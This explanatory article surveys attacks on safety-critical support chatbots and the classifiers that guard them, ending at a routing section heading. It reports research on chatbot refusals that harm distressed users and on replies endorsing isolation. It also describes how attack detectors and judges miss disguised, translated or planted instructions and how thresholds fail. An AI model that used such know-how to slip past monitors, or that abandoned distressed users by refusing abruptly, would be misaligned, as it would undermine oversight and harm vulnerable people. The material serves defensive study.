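# Prompt injection and adversarial misuse of safety-critical support chatbots

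## What a safety-critical support chatbot is and who tries to misuse it

A safety-critical support chatbot is a program that converses with people whom a wrong reply can seriously harm. It runs on a large language model, a system that writes by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text. The chatbot's operator, such as a business or clinic, usually adds a safety layer, meaning everything that screens messages, routes conversations, checks replies or calls in a person. Some people attack this layer for money or amusement, and others try to get around it because they are desperate.

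Mistakes are hardest to undo in mental health support. *It happened to be the perfect thing*, a 2024 interview study, covers nineteen people who used general chatbots for their mental health, many of them often, and some of the experiences they described came close to an emotional sanctuary. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, published in 2026, lists as one risk that people treat such a tool as a crisis service in place of a professional. A medical chatbot answers questions about symptoms and medicines, sometimes with access to the patient's record, so it can harm someone by giving unsafe advice or disclosing a diagnosis. An account-support chatbot helps customers recover a login or change their details, and its worst mistake is giving a stranger control of an account.

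### One harmless message through the safety layer

When a user tells a mental health chatbot that work was stressful and that they feel low, one or more precheck classifiers (models or rules that rate a user's message) score the message before the main model receives it. A risk classifier checks for signs that a person is in danger, while an attack detector checks for attempts to manipulate the system. Neither should flag this message, though both can make mistakes.

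The message then goes to the router, the component that selects which model, agent or person handles it. An agent is a model that can act in other systems through software tools, such as by looking up an order. The router might send the message to a scripted exercise, a specialist agent for questions about medicines, or a member of staff. It sends messages about ordinary low mood to the general model.

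That model receives a bundle of text that contains the system prompt (the operator's instructions on the chatbot's role and limits), the conversation so far, the new message, and any material the software has retrieved, such as a help article or an account record. The model drafts a reply, and an output check screens it before or while the user sees it. If the router or a check triggers a human handoff, or the user asks for one, the software transfers the conversation to a person. Neither happens here, so the reply goes out and a log stores the message, the scores, the reply and any action in other systems.

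*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes a working version of this arrangement in a trial of Woebot, a self-help chatbot. The trial ran in late 2023 on a model that is now several generations old. A risk classifier read everything that users typed freely. Its developers had trained it to detect clear intent to harm oneself or others, or mention of having recently done so. When it detected either, the software withheld the message from the language model and offered the user a list of helplines. A second classifier judged whether the message was on topic and, if it wasn't, steered the user back to the exercise. Its developers counted commands aimed at the system as off topic, so it also partially served as an attack detector. Every prompt included rules against diagnosing or giving medical advice.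 The model's vendor filtered both prompt and reply for harmful content, and a final check tested the reply for the required format and for banned words.

Eighty-one people used this version for two weeks. Two members of the team read each of the model's 2,207 replies and found none that broke the rules. This is a good result for cooperative users but weak evidence about hostile or endangered ones, because the trial excluded anyone with a suicidal plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year, and testers in the rehearsal beforehand played 42 invented personas working through the exercises. The risk classifier's definition also required a clear expression of intent, which leaves out people who only hint at danger.

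Checks like Woebot's differ in how much of a conversation they examine. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review in security research), Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sort protective checks by whether they run before, during or after the model's processing, and by whether they examine single words, whole messages or the whole session. A check that examines one message at a time can pass every message in a conversation that is plainly going wrong. Wang and colleagues also measure how much delay each check adds and how often it flags harmless messages (false positives). They count a jailbreak as successful only if the check allows the exchange and the model produces something harmful. A model can therefore make up for a check's miss by refusing, although the two may well miss the same things.

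Medical and account-support chatbots need further components because they can take actions as well as talk. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sequence for hospitals that begins by verifying the user's identity and limiting the number of requests. Software then screens the input and later checks any action the model requests against a list of permitted ones. A clinician or administrator must approve consequential actions, such as changing a record. This approval differs from a human handoff, which puts a person in contact with the user. The approver sees a proposed action and may never read the conversation.

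### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

All these checks exist because the component in the middle has a peculiar weakness. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (December 2025), explains it by comparison with a much older problem. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and pass the user's text separately, so the database treats that text as data whatever it contains.

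A language model has no such separation. The operator's rules, the user's message and any retrieved document all reach it as a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), from which it predicts the next one. Developers can train a model to give the operator's words priority, or put markers around text that comes from outside. Both methods make the model more likely to respect the boundary, but neither guarantees it the way a database does, so an attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. Operators can apply this test when deciding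 whether to let a chatbot reset passwords or advise on drugs.

Prompt injection is text that a model obeys as an instruction although the operator did not authorise it. The user may type the text (direct prompt injection), or the chatbot may read it in material such as a document or an account record (indirect prompt injection). A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce content that its safety rules forbid. Someone who gets an account chatbot to open another customer's record has used prompt injection, even if the reply contains nothing dangerous in itself. Presenting a request as fiction to obtain unsafe medical advice is a jailbreak, though it may not involve giving the chatbot any orders. An attack can be both, as when a planted document causes a model to drop its safety rules.

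Published taxonomies define jailbreaking and prompt injection differently. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, groups jailbreaks and direct prompt injection as "direct prompting attacks", which the system's main user carries out, and reserves indirect injection for attacks by third parties who control something the model reads. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of risks from a non-profit security foundation, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Goh and colleagues call the two related but distinct. These differences affect comparisons between figures, because a count of prompt injections under OWASP's definition includes jailbreaks that a narrower definition would leave out.

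OWASP kept prompt injection in first place when it revised its LLM Top 10 in August 2026, though its own evidence was mixed. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a software vendor's summary, the project classified 6,639 real incidents, which counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP argues that security teams fight it hard, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. A medical chatbot can injure someone with a confident error even when nobody is attacking it.

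### Categories of attack

The table groups attacks that researchers and security bodies have described publicly. A single attack often combines several categories, so *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, gives each method as many labels as apply.

| Category | Aim | Component under most strain |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding instructions | Make the model put the attacker's orders above the operator's | Main model, attack detector |
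| False identity or purpose | Obtain a reply or action by claiming a role, a right or a harmless reason | Main model, identity checks |
| Disguised wording | Keep a request legible to the model while hiding it from the filters | Precheck classifiers |
| Gradual escalation | Reach forbidden content through steps that each look acceptable | Checks that read one message at a time |
| Planted content | Place instructions in material that the chatbot will read later | Retrieval, main model |
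| Extraction of hidden instructions | Learn the operator's rules, tools or criteria, often to prepare another attack | Main model, output check |
| Misuse of tools | Make the chatbot disclose data, change a record or send a message | Tool permissions, human approval |
| Deliberate false alarms | Waste crisis capacity or block the service for others | Risk classifier, router, human handoff |

NIST gives two explanations for why hand-written jailbreaks succeed. The first, mismatched generalisation, is that a model learns to interpret far more kinds of text than its safety training covers. Disguised wording works because the model can still interpret the request but hasn't been trained to refuse it in that form. The second, competing objectives, is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to withhold harmful content. A false identity or purpose brings these objectives into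 conflict by making compliance seem helpful. Better filters can narrow the gap in coverage, but competing objectives are harder to remove from a support product because its purpose is to respond to what people say about themselves.

Attackers may try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions even when these contain no secrets. According to Respan, OWASP's 2026 list widened this category from the system prompt to everything the application gives the model but hides from the user, including tool descriptions and workflow criteria. In a support chatbot, those criteria may determine when a case goes to a person. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a multi-turn attack raised the average extraction rate across ten models from 17.7 to 86.2 per cent. The models included GPT-4, so the figures are out of date as a measure of current systems. Operators should still write instructions on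 the assumption that users will read them, and should never rely on their secrecy for protection.

Less has been written about deliberate false alarms than about other kinds of misuse. The nearest entry in NIST's taxonomy is the availability attack, in which planted text makes a model useless to its legitimate users or disables one of its functions. Goh and colleagues describe a related problem in which floods of requests use up computing power, and they recommend limiting the number of requests from each internet address. Neither account quite fits a crisis service, where the scarce resource is the attention of trained staff. A limit strict enough to stop a hoaxer could also cut off a frightened person who keeps coming back.

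### Who the adversary is

The least dangerous adversaries are pranksters, who want an absurd or offensive reply to show to others. Thieves want money, data or control of an account and will work patiently to get it, but their repeated attempts can expose them. David C expects attackers to need several attempts before an attack works, and recommends that operators watch their logs for failed tool calls as an early sign.

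A third party can attack the chatbot without ever opening the chat, by planting text in a web page, document or record that the chatbot later reads for someone else. NIST points out that the main user is then often the victim, so a system that monitors only what users type will miss the planted text. OWASP's 2025 entry also includes unintentional injection, in which a person passes on text without knowing that a model will treat it as an instruction.

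The word "adversary" fits the fourth figure badly, because the attacker is also the potential victim. A distressed user may try to get past protections meant for them, whether to obtain information that could be used for self-harm or only to stop the chatbot from suggesting a helpline again. The attempt can look exactly like a prankster's or a thief's, with the same fictional framing or invented profession, so it is often impossible to tell from the text alone which kind of user sent it. NIST mentions banning users whose intentions appear malicious as one possible response to an attack. That is sensible for a thief, but banning someone in a suicidal crisis removes a source of support when they need it most, and the attempt to get around the safeguards may have been the clearest warning in the conversation.

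### When refusing does harm

A shopping assistant that wrongly declines a request only briefly annoys its user, so its operator can have it refuse whenever there is doubt. When a support chatbot wrongly refuses a person in distress, the danger continues after the chat closes, and the operator has lost its chance to notice a change or bring in a person to help.

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals about chatbot refusals, then interviewed 16 of them. Participants rated the psychological effect of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as the midpoint. Users averaged 3.64 and professionals 4.07, with a wide spread in both groups. Short-term effects scored 3.49 and long-term effects 4.07, which suggests that the harm comes early, when a crisis is most dangerous. These numbers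 do not show that refusals are harmful on the whole. Only 13 of the users had met one while seeking support, and the scenarios came from news stories and Reddit posts, in which, as the researchers acknowledge, bad experiences predominate. In the interviews, whether a refusal helped or harmed also depended on what the user had expected, how the chatbot worded it, whether the referral suited the person, and what happened next.

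Other accounts are more alarming but have weaker evidence. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) proposes the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the effect of a warm conversation suddenly turning into a scripted disclaimer. It cites earlier research in which users found such messages arbitrary or unsettling and spoke of having to "fight with AI to get empathy", but it presents no new measurement. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a 2025 systematic review, also reports that some models broke off conversations about suicide without explanation and left users feeling abandoned or disoriented. Neither work establishes how often this happens or how often it leads to more serious harm.

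Still, the mechanism is plausible enough to change the design problem. A chatbot can withhold dangerous information without ending the conversation, either by continuing to talk or by arranging a handoff. Keeping the conversation open also has risks. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) concerns replies to people who have suicidal thoughts and have already refused to contact anyone else. Its coding scheme has separate entries for replies that keep pressing the user to seek outside help, ask what stands in the way, offer to continue the conversation, or endorse the user's wish to confide only in the chatbot. A reply of the last kind can pass every filter because it contains no forbidden content, yet leave the person more isolated.

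## How precheck classifiers score messages and what they miss

Keeping a conversation open or handing it to a person helps only if the safety layer has first identified the messages that need attention. Precheck classifiers do this, but they miss some of those messages and flag others that don't need attention. Their error rates depend heavily on how closely incoming messages resemble the ones their developers trained and tested them on. Most published accuracy figures were measured under easier conditions than real use.

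### Finding a person in danger and finding an attacker

Risk classifiers score a message on what it reveals about a person's state, such as hopelessness or the mention of a plan, while attack detectors score how the text relates to the operator's instructions, for instance through a command addressed to the model or a claim to special authority. Even a perfect attack detector could therefore pass a sincere statement of suicidal intent, because the statement contains no manipulation. A perfect risk classifier could likewise pass a command planted in a customer's order record, because the command may concern only a refund.

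A classifier built to detect attacks can be poorly suited to detecting users at risk. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak detector for 2-Sigma, a training platform where medical students interview patients simulated by a language model. Small language models trained for the task rate each student's message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction from the task. A second classifier then uses the four ratings to decide whether the message is a jailbreak attempt. On 281 messages from conversations kept out of training, the most accurate version caught 82 per cent of the attempts, and about three-quarters of the messages it flagged were real attempts. None of the ratings measures whether the student is safe. A courteous, medically relevant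 message from a person at risk could score well on most of them, while an angry, rambling one could look like a jailbreak.

General moderation tools, which look for content that breaks a platform's rules, can also be poor substitutes for a risk classifier. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared a crisis filter from the health company Verily with two such tools. Language models wrote the 1,800 test messages, half of which showed a crisis, and two clinicians labelled them. OpenAI's moderation model caught 41.9 per cent of the crises. NVIDIA's caught 75.9 per cent but also flagged about a quarter of the harmless messages. Verily's filter caught 99.0 per cent of the crises and flagged 0.8 per cent of the harmless messages.

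Nearly all the authors work for Verily and hold equity in it. The test was easy in that 91 per cent of the crisis messages stated the risk outright, but it put rival tools at a disadvantage because they do not cover every kind of crisis that Verily counted. On a second set of 794 messages about suicide and self-harm alone, OpenAI's tool caught 88.2 per cent. Much of its earlier failure therefore probably came from how its developers had defined the problems it should flag, and less from an inability to detect them.

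Definitions matter just as much for tools that screen for attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran several of these tools on a large collection of public test data. Two are from Meta: Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for malicious prompts, and Llama Guard, a filter for harmful content. The judge in the last column is Llama-3.1-8B, a general model instructed to assess each text.

| Share of texts flagged | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Model as judge |
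|---|---|---|---|
| Open requests for harmful content | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Extraction of hidden information | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| Harmless texts (false alarms) | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

Llama Guard flagged nearly every open request for harmful content but only about a quarter of the instructions planted in outside material. A tool that ProtectAI trained specifically on prompt injection flagged none of the harmful requests. An operator who installs only one of these products as "the safety filter" may therefore miss most or all of one kind of attack.

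### Rules, trained classifiers and judges

The simplest precheck is a set of rules that flags any message containing certain words or patterns. Rules are fast, and staff can see exactly why a message triggered one, but they capture meaning only crudely. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) included a rule set as a baseline in its comparison of seven attack detectors. On ordinary test data, everything the rules flagged was an attack, but they caught only 3.5 per cent of the attacks. They also flagged 22.9 per cent of a separate set of harmless texts about security and AI, because those texts used the vocabulary of attacks to discuss them.

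A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which features of a text go with which label. The most basic kind weighs single words and pairs of words. For other kinds, developers adapt a small language model that already handles grammar and meaning. These models have from tens of millions to several billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which makes them small enough to run before every reply. A related type, called a probe, uses the main model's internal activity as it processes the message. Operators who rent a model from a vendor usually lack the access to its internals that probes need.

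The third option is to use a general language model as a judge, with written instructions on what to flag. Verily's filter works this way, as does the labelling system in *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026), which sorts messages into six kinds of mental health crisis or none. The paper compared three models with four human experts on 206 messages and used the model that agreed with the experts most. An operator can change what a judge counts as dangerous by editing its instructions, without retraining it, but large judges are slow and expensive to run on every message.

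Rewording a judge's instructions can also change its results greatly. Fomin gave one judge four differently worded sets of instructions and tested each on about 10,000 texts. Detection of indirect prompt injection ranged from 11 to 93 per cent, and false alarms from 1.4 to 18.9 per cent. The most sensitive wording flagged 91 per cent of the harmless emails in one collection. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, and a figure measured with one wording is a poor guide to how the judge will perform with another.

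### From a score to a decision

Most trained classifiers, and some judges, produce a score, often between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software flags every message that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of risky or hostile messages that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so the classifier misses fewer risky or hostile messages but flags more harmless ones.

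Researchers often summarise a classifier's performance across all possible thresholds with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe message scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC lets researchers compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, but an operator has to choose one, and the area includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all harmless messages.

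### MindGuard, a risk classifier for whole conversations

*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public account of a risk classifier for a support chatbot. The researchers work at Sword Health, a digital health company, and at two Portuguese research institutes, so the classifier's developer also ran the study. The classifier has two versions, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. It scores each new user message, in the context of the conversation so far, by the probability it assigns to the label "unsafe".

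The classifier sorts messages into three categories: safe, self-harm, and harm to others. Self-harm and harm to others are separate because clinicians have different duties in each case. A patient at risk of suicide needs an assessment and a safety plan. A threat to an identifiable person, or the abuse or neglect of a dependant, may oblige the clinician to protect or report. The safe category is deliberately broad. It includes depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma with no sign of current risk, and metaphors such as drowning in work. A filter that reacts to the topic alone would flag many of these messages and interrupt conversations the product is meant to support.

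Acute crises are rare in real conversations, so the developers created synthetic training data. They worked with clinical experts to write about 300 scenarios, each describing a patient's background, manner of speaking and course of risk, such as a gradual escalation. One language model played the patient while another played the therapist without access to the scenario. A judge model then read each full conversation and labelled every patient message by majority vote over five attempts. It could therefore use later messages to label earlier ones, which the finished classifier cannot do during a live conversation. The developers used the resulting 5,812 labelled turns, 38 per cent of them unsafe, to adapt an existing general safety classifier.

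The test set was built differently, from conversations of about 25 minutes each in which ten psychologists played patients talking to a therapist chatbot. Three other psychologists labelled the patients' messages. The set has 1,134 turns from 67 conversations, and 3.7 per cent of the turns were labelled unsafe. All three raters agreed on 94.4 per cent of turns, a figure raised by the many turns that were obviously safe. They split on roughly 64 turns, more than the 42 labelled unsafe, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.57 out of 1. Some of the classifier's apparent errors may therefore reflect honest disagreement among clinicians.

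| Classifier | AUROC | False positives at 90% true positives | False positives at 95% true positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard, 8 billion parameters | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard, 4 billion parameters | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |

The larger MindGuard model had an AUROC of 0.982, slightly above Llama Guard 3's 0.970. The difference looks bigger at a threshold an operator might choose. When set to catch 95 per cent of unsafe turns, MindGuard wrongly flagged 5.4 per cent of safe ones and Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.8 per cent. MindGuard also beat gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model many times its size, which suggests that clinical definitions and suitable training examples mattered more than model size.

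These figures rest on 42 unsafe turns, so a single turn moves the true positive rate by more than two percentage points. The 95 per cent threshold also came from the test results, whereas an operator has to set one before the messages arrive. When Farinhas and colleagues used the model's ordinary labels instead of a tuned threshold, the 8-billion-parameter version caught all 22 turns about harm to others but missed 5 of the 20 about self-harm. With so few cases, the true miss rate for self-harm could plausibly be between about 11 and 47 per cent.

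The developers then tested whether the classifier changed a chatbot's behaviour. They wrote 145 scripts in which a simulated patient opens with something ordinary, such as stress at work, and introduces a crisis at a set point. They ran each script five times, producing 725 conversations. When MindGuard flagged a message, the software prompted the therapist model to respond to the danger. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot carried on with routine therapy and took no immediate safety step. With GLM-4.6, an open model, as the therapist, the 4-billion-parameter version of MindGuard cut attack success from 25.1 to 7.6 per cent. Replies that encouraged or normalised harm fell from 13.7 to 3.3 per cent. Two other therapist models showed the same pattern.

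The word "attack" is a little misleading, because the simulated patients mostly disclosed danger and did not try to defeat the filter. The experiment shows that a risk classifier can prompt a chatbot to act on a late disclosure, but it leaves resistance to deliberate manipulation largely untested. Every script contained a crisis, so a classifier that flagged everything would have done very well. GLM-4.6 played the patients and labelled their messages in the training data, then played the therapist and judged the outcomes in the experiment, so anything it consistently missed could have gone unnoticed throughout the study. The fall in attack success is large enough that it probably reflects a real benefit, but an independent test with human patients could give quite different percentages.

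### Why most alarms can be false

A low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because safe messages far outnumber dangerous ones. The deciding quantity is the base rate, meaning how common the thing being looked for is in real traffic. Suppose that 10,000 turns reach the larger MindGuard and 370 are unsafe, the same share as in its test set. At a true positive rate of 95 per cent it flags about 352 of them. It also flags 5.4 per cent of the other 9,630, which is about 520 false alarms. Of 872 alarms in all, 40 per cent are right. In general, with *b* for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

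share of alarms that are right = (TPR × *b*) ÷ (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*))

Real traffic probably has a smaller share of high-risk messages than the test set, since the designers asked the psychologists for high-risk conversations as well as low-risk ones. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.05 per cent of ChatGPT messages show signs of possible suicide planning or intent. A dedicated mental health service would see a higher rate, and OpenAI's category is narrower than MindGuard's, so the figure gives a rough idea of the lower end of the range.

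| Base rate | Unsafe turns in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 370 | 352 | 520 | 40% |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 535 | 15% |
| 0.05% | 5 | about 5 | 540 | under 1% |

Whether these numbers are tolerable depends on what an alarm does. If it adds a gentle question about safety to the next reply, several false alarms for each true one may be acceptable. If it summons a clinician, staff will soon face more alarms than they can read attentively, and may start to dismiss them by habit. False alarms also accumulate over a conversation. In a safe exchange of 17 turns, about the average length in the MindGuard test, a 5.4 per cent error rate per turn would give a 61 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real figure is likely lower. Even so, users could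 encounter false alarms often, despite the low rate per message.

A classifier whose alarms are usually right can still miss most crises. When Nelson and colleagues projected their results to a base rate of 2 per cent, 89.5 per cent of alarms from OpenAI's moderation model were right, against 71.6 per cent for Verily's filter. But OpenAI's model missed more than half of the crises. Verily's filter did worse on the second set of messages, where its false positive rate rose from 0.8 to 14.1 per cent. At the same base rate, only about one in eight of its alarms would then be right. Nelson and colleagues conclude that their filter should screen messages for human reviewers and should not act alone.

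### How attack detectors perform on unfamiliar data

Verily's extra false alarms are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was built or tuned on and the data it is used on. Attack detectors are especially prone to it because users' topics and attackers' methods keep changing. Several studies from 2026 measured how much accuracy detectors retain when the data shifts.

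Fomin noted that attack detectors score suspiciously well in their developers' tests. Researchers usually pool several collections of text, train on most of the pool and test on the remainder. Fomin did this with 18 public datasets containing 105,000 texts, using a simple probe on Llama-3.1-8B, and got an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin instead held out one dataset at a time and trained on the others, the AUROC fell to 0.912. This means the chance that a random attack scores below a random harmless text rose from 0.4 to 8.8 per cent. Across four models, the drop in AUROC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

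One likely cause is that many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so a classifier can label a text correctly by recognising its source, without learning anything about attacks. A separate classifier identified a text's source up to 96.6 per cent of the time. This can't be the full explanation, because accuracy also fell on datasets that mix both kinds of text, and seven standard remedies closed less than one percentage point of the gap between pooled and held-out tests. MindGuard's developers avoided the crudest form of this problem, because a language model played the patients in its training conversations and people played them in its test conversations.

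Shire and Kim studied harmless messages that resemble attacks. They trained three detectors and tested them alongside four released ones. On ordinary test data, their best detector flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless texts and had an F1 score of 0.988, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But it flagged 31.4 per cent of 872 harmless texts taken from public collections on subjects such as security and prompt design.

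Moving the threshold did not fix the false positives, because most of the harmless texts scored either below 0.1 or above 0.9, and the wrongly flagged ones had scores similar to those of attacks. No threshold let any of the three detectors keep F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10 per cent of the harmless texts; the best detector's lowest false positive rate averaged 22.6 per cent. Adding harmless texts that resemble attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false positives on texts written in the same style, but most of those on texts from other sources remained.

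Shire and Kim stress that they chose the texts to provoke mistakes and that the rates do not predict ordinary use. Two of their detectors raised almost no false alarms on harmless medical texts, but each flagged about a quarter of the harmless legal texts. An account-support chatbot could well have a false-alarm rate closer to the legal one, because its customers have good reason to write about passwords, security warnings and suspicious messages. An operator can only find out by testing the detectors on its own traffic.

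### Thresholds that stop working

A classifier that still ranks messages well can fail if its threshold no longer suits the traffic. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released detectors, one from ProtectAI and two versions of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts in a clean dataset, then left it unchanged for other kinds of text. The detectors missed between 1 and 14 per cent of familiar jailbreaks. They missed 69, 69 and 97 per cent of attacks in which an instruction in a document tried to divert the model from its task without asking for anything harmful.

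Biswas reports that, on average, the detectors rated the attacks they missed as 99 to 100 per cent likely to be harmless. This is partly because the thresholds were 0.028 or lower, so any missed attack necessarily scored close to zero. The average score for all the diverting instructions, caught and missed together, is more informative. It was about 0.003 for the larger Prompt Guard 2. An operator who sends only borderline cases to a human reviewer would therefore miss most of these attacks.

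Calibration error, a standard check of the scores, can also hide the problem. It measures how far scores differ from the actual frequency of attacks. Among texts scored 0.1, for example, about one in ten should be an attack. For planted scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a low calibration error of 0.06 over all texts, but 0.91 over the attacks alone. Most of the test documents were harmless, and the model's accurate scores on those kept the overall error low.

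Biswas also ran the planted instructions against two small open models to see whether the missed attacks mattered. About two in five worked, and the two more accurate detectors had missed between 53 and 68 per cent of those. The attacks they missed worked about as often as the ones they caught, so the detectors were not selectively stopping the dangerous ones. This lack of selectivity is more worrying than the success rate, which is a poor guide to current products because the models were old and had no other defence.

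Biswas's fourth detector, a general model used as a judge, is the clearest example of how a threshold can fail. On the diverting instructions it had an AUROC of 0.909, so it usually scored attacks above harmless documents. It still missed 80.5 per cent of the attacks because they scored below the threshold, which Biswas had set on a different kind of data.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) examined the same problem at a fixed false-alarm rate. It tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, on four older open models and twelve families of jailbreak. The researchers set the thresholds so that 5 per cent of tidy, curated instructions would trigger an alarm. When they applied those thresholds to prompts from real chatbot users, one detector flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 per cent, depending on the model. Real users' prompts are less tidy than curated instructions,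 and the detector treated some of that difference as a sign of attack.

Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought false alarms back towards the false-alarm budget, but the detectors missed more attacks. With a 5 per cent budget, average detection across the twelve families ranged from 8.5 to 74.2 per cent, depending on the detector and model. With a 1 per cent budget, no detector averaged more than 41.6 per cent, although average AUROC reached 0.962. Even a 1 per cent budget allows 100 false alarms in every 10,000 harmless messages, so it is not especially strict for a support service.

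The averages hide some nearly total failures. On one model, a detector had an AUROC of 0.918 for a particular family of jailbreaks but caught only 0.2 per cent of them when false positives were limited to 5 per cent. This can happen when the attacks score higher than most harmless messages but lower than the top few per cent, where a strict threshold has to be set. On another model, detection of the same family rose from 11 to 100 per cent as the false positive rate went from 5.4 to 7.6 per cent. A small change in users' habits could shift detection this much even if nobody changed the detector's settings.

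Tehabsim and colleagues found that giving a detector examples of a family of attacks it misses can make it worse at detecting others. Some detectors compare each message with a stored set of reference texts. On one model, adding examples of the missed family to that set raised its detection from 0.2 to 100 per cent, but average detection of the other families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 per cent. On a different model, the same change did not improve detection of the target family and cut detection of the others from 47.2 to 9.5 per cent. Operators who update a detector after an incident need to retest it on everything it used to catch.

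All of these tests used fixed collections of attacks. An adaptive attacker, who revises each attempt based on how the defence responds, is harder to stop.

### Why dangerous messages get through

The simplest reason a classifier misses an attack is unfamiliar wording. Shire and Kim tested 405 attacks whose characters had been altered without changing the meaning. Their own detectors, trained on the same kinds of disguise, caught 97 to 99 per cent, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 32 per cent and Llama Guard 48 per cent. Changing the language can also make attacks harder to detect. In a study by Tehabsim and colleagues, a detector caught 75 per cent of one family of translation-based attacks on one model and 3 per cent on another.

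A classifier can miss people in danger even when they aren't disguising anything, because they may write in slang, in dialect or in a language that the developers never tested. The messages in Nelson and colleagues' study were all in English. Fewer than one crisis message in ten used slang or coded terms, and fewer than one in ten hinted at harm without stating it. A filter can score 99 per cent on such a set and still do poorly on messages from the people who find it hardest to say what is wrong.

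Missing context causes a different kind of error. OpenAI acknowledges in a statement on its safety work that signs of risk may be subtle or spread across several messages. The attack detectors that Shire and Kim compared assess each text in isolation. MindGuard reads the current conversation but no earlier ones, so it could miss a decline over several weeks in which no single session looks alarming. More capable models do not necessarily solve this problem. Arnaiz-Rodriguez had five general models reply to 2,046 single messages, and all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. The lack of conversation history made their task harder, but any precheck that examines one message at a time has the same limitation.

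Judges are themselves vulnerable to prompt injection, because the text they assess may contain instructions aimed at them. When Biswas added such an instruction to about 210 malicious texts, the judge's miss rate rose from 71 to 81 per cent, although it caught ten attacks it had previously missed. The same instruction lowered the miss rates of two conventional classifiers, from 56 to 4 per cent and from 68 to 19 per cent, because it resembled the attacks in their training data. A judge and a small classifier may therefore each catch attacks of this kind that the other misses, though Biswas tested only one form of the instruction.

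Finally, prechecks miss some harmful messages because the filter is usually weaker than the model it guards. It runs on every message, so it has to use little compute, and the main model can understand some texts that the filter cannot. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, no filter can reliably tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings. The proof assumes that harmless prompts are highly varied and that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that anyone can lock quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation.

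The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that any chatbot on the market is one, and it does not show how often a real filter would fail. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct for the proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography which once looked artificial have later led to real thefts. The theorem would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but that filter would need about as much computation to run, and the operator would need some reason to trust it. Ball and colleagues also prove a related limit for output checks. Operators should therefore treat a precheck as a way to reduce the number of attacks, never as proof that the remaining messages are safe. The theorem has little bearing on risk classifiers, because someone who only hints at suicide is not engineering a message to defeat a filter.

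## How routing works and how conversations end up in the wrong place

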